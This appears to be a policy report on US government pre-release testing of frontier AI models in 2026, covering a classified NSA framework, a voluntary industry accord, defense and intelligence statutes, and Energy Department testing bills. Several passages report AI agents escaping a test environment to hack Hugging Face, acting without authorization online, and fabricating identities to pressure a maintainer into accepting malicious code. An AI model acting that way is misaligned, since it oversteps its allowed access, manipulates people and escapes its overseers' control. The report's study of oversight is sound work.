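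Reports disagree about whether the framework was finished. Axios called it recently completed, while Forlini wrote that the companies had reviewed a current draft and suggested another event. Two of Mitchell's sources said some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

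One known term exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told developers of this exemption at the August meeting, though Mitchell's sources said the administration might include these models later. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

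The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A company that finds a dangerous model running on its own servers can add safeguards or switch the model off. But it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing after release comes too late to contain them. The better argument for the exemption is commercial, because American open-weight developers compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA and delay release.

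Incidents that summer exposed another gap. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. On the day of the August meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

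A review shortly before release would do little about accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while the developer was still testing its models. The benchmark that Trump ordered measures how well a model can hack, so it would not show which models are prone to hacking targets that nobody told them to attack, as happened in the summer's incidents.

### Who is taking part

The White House has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part in the process. That is good evidence that they were consulted, but it does not show that any of them submitted a model.

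The clearest examples of cooperation came before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini describes the framework as a likely attempt to formalize such cooperation.

Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier model companies were under way, but he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

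"Access" can also mean using the models, not just testing them. The NSA might use a model through a company's service, as any customer would, or run a copy inside a government network. On June 5 Trump signed a separate directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Kosiba's wish for "all" the models may therefore stem as much from this directive as from the testing program.

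The NSA both tests and uses these models. The New York Times reported that the agency was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If the NSA finds that a model is very good at hacking, it has reason to want the model for its own use. That doesn't make its tests unreliable, and regular use probably teaches its staff a good deal about a model, but a company has reason to want written limits on what the NSA may do with a model submitted for testing. The order calls for restrictions on use, but they are in the confidential framework.

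### The complaints about secrecy, and the replies

Warner and the four other Democratic senators released their letter on the day of the August meeting with companies. Their complaint about opaque standards was partly about fairness, since a company that does not know how officials judge risk cannot predict when they will intervene. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, made a similar point to the Daily Signal, saying that no one understood well what would put a model "in the penalty box".

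According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller developers objected that secrecy favors insiders. Critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The companies at the meeting could start preparing for the tests, while Axios reported that those without an invitation did not know what the framework contained. Allied governments may have been no better informed, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

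Administration supporters defended the secrecy on the grounds that it served national security and that the framework was still changing. A column in Semafor also defended it, arguing that there was not yet much to hide, but conceded that nobody would trust secret methods for approving medicines.

The security argument is sound for the benchmark but much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, how long each step takes and who may become a trusted partner. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His criticism is telling because the institute, a think tank, generally favors light regulation.

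Cairncross has argued more broadly for keeping the arrangement informal. He told the security conference that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours, and he called for a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information. AI does change so fast that writing a fixed list of tests into law would work poorly. But Congress could require access and let the agencies keep updating the tests, and the procedure could be public while remaining flexible.

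Critics have also tried to get documents through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy of the framework, calling final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch in court, has sued for records.

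The act lets agencies withhold properly classified information, confidential business information and internal advice that precedes a decision. The exemption for advice generally does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted, so if the framework was finished in August, officials would find it harder to withhold the whole document as a draft. They could still try to black out the passages about the benchmark, and a judge can inspect disputed pages in private before ruling.

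### The September accord

Pressure on the administration grew in September as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed more cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. Some of OpenAI's cases involved US government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier in the month Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

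On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They also agreed on protections against models accessing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six.

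The accord covers what a company does with a dangerous model internally, which the June order largely leaves out. Its weakness is enforcement. None of the reported commitments gives a government agency access to a model, and private auditors would normally lack the nuclear and intelligence secrets that set government testing apart. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

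Much still depended on a company's own judgment. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. It had already paused training of its most capable models.

The executive order that Trump signed alongside the accord directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October the NSA's AI Security Center was calling itself the Super Intelligence Security Center. The old name remains in the law that Congress passed, because an executive order cannot amend a statute. In bills and agency documents, both names refer to the same office.

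### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

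Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It is due on February 1, 2027, if the 120 days began with the announcement, or on February 13 if they began on October 16, when *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group was starting work. The present Congress ends on January 3, before either date, so the members now considering testing bills will have to decide without the assessment.

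The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 16 CAISI, the NSA's center and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies advise developers to limit an agent's access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of its reach. This advice is sensible after the summer's break-ins, but companies are not required to follow it.

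### What binds anyone in law

Executive Order 14409 binds federal officials. The president can dismiss most senior officials who ignore it, but nobody outside the government can use the order to make the NSA run a test or share a result. The September order on terminology also binds agencies and does not change what companies must do. Neither the accord nor the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force placed a new legal duty on developers. If a company has signed an agreement with the government under the August framework, the agreement's nondisclosure terms may well be enforceable, but no such agreement is public.

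A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke public promises about privacy. A company that advertised the accord's independent audits to customers but never held them could face a similar case. Investors could also sue a company selling shares if it misled them about its safety controls, and Anthropic publicly filed for a stock market listing on October 26.

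Ferguson's position as a vice chair matters because the task force has no known power to compel a company to hand over anything, but the FTC can issue subpoenas. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and on the companies' safeguards. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

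## What have defense and intelligence acts already authorized?

The defense and intelligence acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 contain more than a dozen provisions on AI. The main testing provisions direct agencies to write guidance on protecting AI systems, or to test the AI they use or may buy. None of these requires a company to let the government examine a commercial model before its public release. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would go a little further by offering a government test-bed, a secure computing environment in which approved people could test a model, but only if the company that owns it consents.

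### The AI Security Center's founding law

Section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 IAA, the law behind the NSA's AI Security Center, is very short. In the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, the center has these functions:

1. developing guidance to prevent or mitigate "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques;
2. promoting secure ways of adopting AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems;
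3. anything else that the NSA's director considers appropriate.

Counter-artificial intelligence means extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is copying a model's abilities by asking it thousands of questions. The definition covers attacks on AI, whereas the bills now before Congress mostly concern attacks that use AI. The two overlap somewhat, because bypassing a model's safeguards is a form of manipulation that can also yield weapons advice. But a center that only protected AI systems would have little reason to test a model's answers about nerve agents.

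The catch-all third function fills much of this gap by letting the director assign the center to test commercial models, so the NSA's classified tests under Executive Order 14409 fall well within that function. But the list of functions only determines what the center's staff may work on, so a company that ignored a request from the center would not violate section 6504.

According to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024), the center had already published guidance on deploying AI securely before Congress passed the law, and officials wanted closer relationships with leading AI companies to stop foreign governments from tampering with their models or stealing their advances. The law mainly gave the center some protection from closure. The director cannot close it until three years after enactment, in late December 2027, and must explain the decision to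 the intelligence committees at least six months beforehand. Congress did not guarantee the center any budget, staff or amount of testing.

### The test-bed that Congress dropped

An earlier version of section 6504, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), was more ambitious. It was part of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), which Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported to the full chamber on June 3, 2024. Section 505 listed a research test-bed first among the center's functions. The NSA would have subsidized academics and private-sector researchers who used the test-bed to study AI security, and they could have worked there on companies' proprietary models "with the consent of the vendors". The Secure AI Act of 2024, which Warner and Tillis had introduced a month earlier,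 also proposed a center with a test-bed.

The version of section 6504 that Congress enacted that December omitted the test-bed and an instruction to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. It also omitted a clause telling the director to set up ways for independent researchers to access companies' models, possibly including "contractual incentives". Even that clause would have applied only if companies had volunteered their models.

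The two texts do not show who removed these parts or why. Possible reasons include the cost of a subsidized test-bed and some Republicans' distrust of the Biden-era institute. Negotiators may also have had no particular objection to testing. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) notes that they left many AI bills out of that year's compromise.

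The Senate text did not propose compulsory testing, so the omission was not a vote against it. The director could still build a test-bed under the catch-all function. The more significant loss may have been the Senate's rule that the NSA could restrict what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. Outsiders have no comparable assurance about the tests under Executive Order 14409.

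### The fiscal 2026 act

Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is that year's Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA). The table below covers the provisions most relevant to testing, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning is corrupting the data a model learns from.

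| Section | Who must act | What they must do | AI concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Defense Department | Set a security policy covering risks such as jailbreaks and data poisoning | Systems the department uses |
| 1513 | Defense Department | Develop security requirements for procurement | Systems the department buys |
| 1533 | A Defense Department team | Develop a framework for assessing models, including testing procedures | Models the department develops or buys |
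| 1534 | A Defense Department task force | Develop isolated computing environments, or "sandboxes" | The department's own experiments and training |
| 6601 | NSA director | Write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states | AI systems and their supply chain |
| 6602 | Intelligence community's chief information and AI officers | Find systems that other agencies could reuse, and adopt supporting policies and contract terms | Systems intelligence agencies commonly use |
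| 6603 | Intelligence community | Create policies for testing standards | Common agency uses, including public models in classified settings |

All of these duties fall on officials. Section 1513 could lead to conditions in a company's contract, but a company can avoid those by not selling to the department.

Section 1533 comes closest to authorizing tests of new commercial models. According to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), it requires a team led by the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to set up a framework for evaluating the models the department already uses and to write guidelines for those it is considering. If a company offered the department a model before releasing it publicly, officials could use the framework to test it before release.

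The test would still have a different purpose. A buyer wants to know whether a model is reliable and secure and follows its users' instructions. A model could do very well on all of this and still give useful advice to a terrorist, because buyers do not usually consider broad knowledge a fault. A company could also avoid the test by not offering its model.

According to Apollo, section 224 lets the secretary of defense set up AI institutes, whose work would include test-beds for "pre-deployment evaluation". In the armed forces, deployment usually means putting a system into service, so a model that the public has used for a year may not yet be deployed at the Pentagon. Someone searching the act for pre-deployment testing could therefore easily mistake section 224 for the authority that the bills in Congress would create.

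Apollo thinks the provisions could do a lot for AI security, and that seems right for the government's own systems. But Apollo specializes in testing models for deceptive and other unwanted behavior, so it stands to benefit from greater government demand for such tests.

Summaries of the intelligence provisions differ on which section covers model evaluation. The Congressional Research Service attributes the standards for judging a model's performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness to section 6603. Lawfare describes section 6602 as requiring each agency to track similar qualities in the AI it buys or builds. In both accounts, the agencies are checking their own tools. Section 6603 also has a part about publicly available models, but those models have already been released, so it applies too late for a pre-release test.

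Section 6601 could be more useful to a developer, since the NSA knows a lot about how foreign spies steal secrets. Better protection for model weights would make the country safer whether or not anyone tests the model. But companies are free to ignore the guidance. Apollo reads the section as requiring the NSA to find vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems, and the NSA would need the developer's cooperation to do that for an unreleased commercial model.

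Congress took the same approach even with AI that it considers dangerous. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally. It controls only what the department uses, so American businesses can still use DeepSeek. The department can grant waivers for research and evaluation, so its staff may still be able to test the banned models. The Institute for Law & AI compares the ban with the fiscal 2019 NDAA's restrictions on government use of equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

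Section 1535 sets up a committee to prepare the Defense Department for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that matches human experts across most fields. The committee must develop a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems and consider how commanders could override them. This work covers the most capable future models, but only the department's use of them.

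### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, reported S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from the Senate Intelligence Committee on May 20, 2026. Section 704 would amend section 6504 to bring back the test-bed in almost the same words as in 2024, but would add explicit support for "pre-deployment testing" of companies' proprietary models. Vendors would still have to consent, whereas Warner's S. 5061 would make access compulsory.

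The NSA would subsidize private-sector and academic researchers, while other federal agencies would pay the cost of using the test-bed. Paying could be difficult for CAISI, which has a small budget. The bill would also revive the 2024 rule limiting the NSA's power to restrict publication.

In return for taking part, companies would get security guidance based on the tests, covering threats to the models themselves and the ways foreign actors might use them for hacking, weapons development or surveillance. The 2024 text had nothing comparable on misuse, so section 704 would bring the center's statutory work much closer to what people usually mean by national-security testing. However, the section describes misuse only by foreign actors, which is an odd gap because a domestic terrorist could ask a model for the same help.

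Companies could choose whether to follow the guidance. Section 704 sets no minimum testing period and does not make a model's release depend on the results, so a developer could release a model before testing finished and ignore the findings. The developers most likely to participate are those that already cooperate with CAISI and the NSA. Section 704 might give them a better place for testing and give outside researchers access to it, but it would do little about a developer that refused.

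The drafting of section 704 also needs work. It directs the NSA to use infrastructure provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Trump had rescinded 16 months before the committee reported the bill. The 2024 text contained the same instruction, but the order was still in force then. Some of the computing resources set up under the order may have outlived it, but a reference to a rescinded order is a poor basis for a new program. Section 704 also names no sum for the test-bed. Most IAA amounts are in a classified schedule, so the public could not tell whether the committee had set money aside.

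Other parts of S. 4615 deal with frontier models without requiring companies to submit them. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program for the NSA's center to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the Defense Department or intelligence agencies. The program could not set "standards, requirements, or best practices governing artificial intelligence development or deployment", and taking part would not count as government approval of a company's products.

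Section 703 would have intelligence agencies review their testing methods and benchmarks to make sure these keep up with the systems being evaluated. Under section 708, the intelligence agencies' research arm would use frontier models in sandbox demonstrations to look for weaknesses in the agencies' own systems. The government could run these demonstrations with models it had licensed in the ordinary way.

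The Senate Intelligence Committee has advanced the test-bed under both a Democratic and a Republican chairman. This suggests that testing with consent has support in both parties, though the 2024 version left the committee and did not become law.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills and the Harrigan amendment

The defense bills for fiscal 2027 are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. House members introduced H.R. 8800 on May 13, and the Senate committee reported S. 4784 on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 in favor of taking up S. 4784, short of the 60 votes needed to proceed.

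Neither bill is known to require companies to submit models for testing. Accounts of the bills have focused on the war in Iran, voter identification, Asia policy and technology exports. The evidence is weaker than for S. 4615 because defense bills are very long, and journalists could miss a short section on AI testing. A mandate on the country's largest AI companies would probably have drawn lobbying and news coverage, but a voluntary program might not have.

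In June, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed an amendment to the House bill on advanced AI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Defense Department to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Officials would define levels of advanced AI by abilities such as hacking, weapons knowledge and strategic deception. They would also run secret war games and plan how to work with AI developers in a crisis.

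Under Harrigan's most far-reaching proposals, the department would consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets to stop dangerous AI from spreading. It would also assess whether to run its own secure project to build artificial general intelligence. To keep its staff up to date, the department would send them to leading AI companies and laboratories for at least 90 days at a time.

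The amendment does not require a company to hand over a model. Officials would review developers' published safety policies, along with scientific and classified documents, which is much easier than testing a model but tells them less about it. The amendment could lead to such a requirement indirectly, because the department would have to identify gaps in its legal authority to deal with AI emergencies and could recommend new laws. If its war games kept failing because officials could not examine a model in time, the department would have a strong argument for a law requiring access.

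Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill. The House Rules Committee usually decides which amendments the full House may consider, and most of those then need a vote. The filed text does not show whether the House considered Harrigan's amendment, and Lee's report on the passage of H.R. 8800 does not mention it. The amendment is most safely treated as a proposal until the final text appears.

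### The final text in December 2026

Congressional leaders had not released the final defense package by December 4. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it could come within days. The Congressional Research Service notes that committee leaders skipped a formal conference committee for fiscal years 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. If they do so again, a version of section 704 could appear in the package, or disappear again, without further public debate.

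The technology measures attracting attention that week concerned chips. Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, endorsed a group of bills to tighten controls on sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. One bill would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, so the episode shows the power of committee chairs.

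The chip bills also show that an NDAA can impose duties on private technology companies. The fiscal 2019 NDAA did so through the Export Control Reform Act, which governs private exporters. The lack of an AI testing mandate in recent defense acts therefore reflects what Congress has been willing to pass. Supporters could still use an NDAA to enact a mandate, but they need consent from the committees with jurisdiction and enough votes, and they are not known to have secured either for this year's package.

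### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The present Congress has until January 3 to finish the fiscal 2027 bills. If it doesn't, the bills lapse and Democratic chairs can write their own versions in the new Congress. Republican leaders therefore have a strong reason to finish in December. Democrats who want compulsory testing have some reason to wait, but few members want to be responsible for ending the NDAA's long record of annual passage.

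The larger effect will probably be on the bills for fiscal 2028, which the committees will start writing in the spring. Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, is set to replace House Speaker Mike Johnson, who says AI companies can police themselves. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, is in line to lead it. Warner, who wrote the bill requiring access for the NSA, would normally be next in line to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee. As chair, he could put that requirement in the committee's first draft of the IAA, which would leave him in a much stronger position than trying to add it later.

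Voters have given the new majority some encouragement. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice of candidate. The poll is good evidence that voters are concerned, but only weak evidence that they support any particular bill, since a voter angry about a data center's electricity use may have no opinion on classified testing.

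Democrats also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Jeffries had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House and Senate committee on AI. If the existing committees keep control, the defense and intelligence committees may want the NSA to run the tests, while others may prefer the Commerce Department.

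The Democrats' majorities are not large enough to pass a mandate alone. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by prolonging debate. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, if every member voted. The NDAA is attractive because a president who objected to a testing section would have to veto the whole defense bill. Trump did veto the fiscal 2021 NDAA for other reasons, but Congress overrode him with votes from both parties.

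## What would the bills giving the tests to the Energy Department do?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would make companies that train very large models take part in an Energy Department testing program. They would have to hand over whatever the program needed, including model weights, and a company that refused could not lawfully release its model. But the bill sets no safety standard, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had tested badly. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, and the Senate has not voted on it. An earlier bill, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for the department's AI work, including some work on risks, but would have placed no duty on companies.

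### Why the Energy Department

S. 2938 gives no reason for assigning the tests to the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* makes a case for the department in its opening findings. The findings say the department has 17 national laboratories and more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. They also call NNSA's data on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons the "foremost datasets in the world" and state that NNSA runs classified computers to maintain the nuclear stockpile.

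These findings come from lawmakers who wanted to give the department money, but their point about secrets is hard to dispute, and NNSA has already used its knowledge to test Anthropic's models. The supercomputers are a weaker argument, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

The case for the department is also weaker for much of what S. 2938 would have it study. The bill would require it to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, an adversary's use of a model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a model deceives the people operating it. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", although the department's weapons scientists have no particular insight into the job market.

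In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Cantwell, the Washington senator who is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested dividing the work. The aide said that tests of whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national-security expertise, while private testers might be well suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This division seems sensible for tests that use no secrets. If the testers needed a company's model weights, the Energy Department's laboratories would still have an advantage, because they already guard material that foreign spies want.

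### The computing threshold

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. 30,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need a little over three months to do that many. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government.

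Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model learns from) and then by six. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would require about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can work out whether the bill covers its model without asking an official. It can't do that with the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which is secret. A definition based on ability, like the one in Warner's bill, requires someone to measure what a model can do before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

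S. 2938 relies on training computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that matched today's 10^26-operation models would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and the bill would cover neither. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with relatively little computation. The bill does not specify whether the large model's training counts toward the small one's total. It also does not count the computation a model uses after training, though many models do better on hard problems when given more time.

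A small model built especially for hacking could therefore be more dangerous than a large general one and still fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and some will use them to build models for making films or forecasting the weather. The bill would treat these models the same as one that can write malicious code.

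S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition by rule, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That requires both chambers and normally the president's signature, so it is nearly as hard as passing a new law. This keeps the department from expanding its own authority, which should appeal to people who distrust regulators, but the definition would probably fall behind the technology. A better design might keep the numerical threshold as an automatic trigger and let the department add a smaller model when it had evidence that the model was dangerous.

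The threshold applies to systems, but the duties fall on any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" one for commercial use. A startup that downloaded a very large open-weight model and retrained it heavily could become a covered developer, even if it did only a tiny share of the computation. The bill does not define a substantial modification. A person can also become a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", although a system does not cross the threshold until its training has used enough computation. The sponsors apparently wanted the department involved early, but a company's lawyers could argue that no duty applies until the total passes 10^26.

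### What a developer must do before release

A covered developer would have to participate in the program and provide, on request, the "materials and information necessary" to run it. The department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. It would not have to request all of these for every test. It might need only a working copy of the model to test its knowledge of weapons, but having the weights would make a search for hidden abilities much more effective.

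This is much stronger access than any company is known to have promised the whole government. But the bill has no rules on how the department must guard the weights, who may see them or when the department must delete them, and it does not bar other uses of a model submitted for testing. The department's existing rules for secret material and the criminal law on leaking trade secrets would cover some of this. Even the 2024 bill, which made testing voluntary, would have required the department to protect the information companies submitted.

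The main sanction is a ban on deployment. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. That would include giving a model to a few trusted partners. It would also include publishing a model's weights, whereas the administration's framework exempts open-weight models. The definition probably also covers models already on the market, because a company that keeps selling access to a model is still providing access.

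The bill is an access requirement, the third of the four legal steps, although its ban on release makes it look like the fourth. Developers may not release a model unless they have participated in the program and given the department what it asked for. They do not need the department's approval, and no test result makes a release illegal. Briefly's report that systems must meet specified safety criteria goes further than the bill's text. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* is closer to the text, reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

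The boundary could still shift in practice because the bill does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test. An energy secretary could decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are complete, then delay a release by testing slowly. The developer could reply that it had handed over everything requested and that the bill requires the department only to "offer" tests. A court might have to settle the dispute. Congress could avoid it by letting a developer that had cooperated release its model after a fixed period, such as Warner's 21 days.

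Another drafting problem is that the ban has no start date, so it would normally apply upon enactment, while the department would have 90 days from then to establish the program. Read literally, the ban could stop every covered release until the program was established. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but adding a sentence to delay the ban would be safer.

A person who broke the duties or the ban would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, ten times the minimum in Warner's bill. A month's violation would cost at least $30 million, which might ruin a startup. But a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might accept the minimum fine to beat a rival to market. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much higher. It does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who would impose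 it.

### The tests and the plan for permanent oversight

The department would have to offer "standardized and classified testing", which could build on NNSA's existing work for nuclear questions. Its testers would try to get past a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, along with "blind" evaluations. The bill does not define "blind", but the term usually means that evaluators do not know whose model they are judging, which makes it harder for them to favor a company.

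Each participant would get a formal report on the risks found, and the department would recommend ways to contain or reduce them. Developers would not have to follow the recommendations.

The bill does not require the department to publish the test reports, which go to the companies, or the oversight plan, which goes to Congress. The public would therefore learn much less than Sen. Josh Hawley has suggested. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from his office, promises "real transparency" and quotes him as saying that the bill would help "Congress and the American people" understand the risks. An unclassified public summary of each year's results would bring the bill closer to its sponsors' description.

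The sponsors meant the tests mainly as preparation for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would give Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, so the department might well propose the approval requirement that S. 2938 leaves out. The plan would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically.

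The bill's most radical instruction is for the department to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The instruction would not authorize anyone to carry out these options, and the government would need other legal authority to take over a company.

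The timetable for the first plan is tight. If the department took all 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days left to test models and draw conclusions for the whole industry, which is less time than NNSA spent red teaming just Claude. The first plan would probably be based on a few early tests, so the yearly updates would be more useful.

The program in S. 2938 would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill specifies no funding for the program, so the department would have to find money in its existing budget or wait for the appropriations committees. Companies that failed to take part could face heavy fines even if Congress had not funded the program.

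### The 2024 bill and laboratory test-beds

The Department of Energy AI Act took nearly the opposite approach. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, but given the department no power over companies. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

The department would have used the money to build AI models and computing systems for science, energy and national security. It would have set up at least eight research centers at national laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million a year, and hired and trained at least 500 researchers. Together the centers would have received at least $240 million a year, a tenth of the total, so the department would have had wide discretion over the rest.

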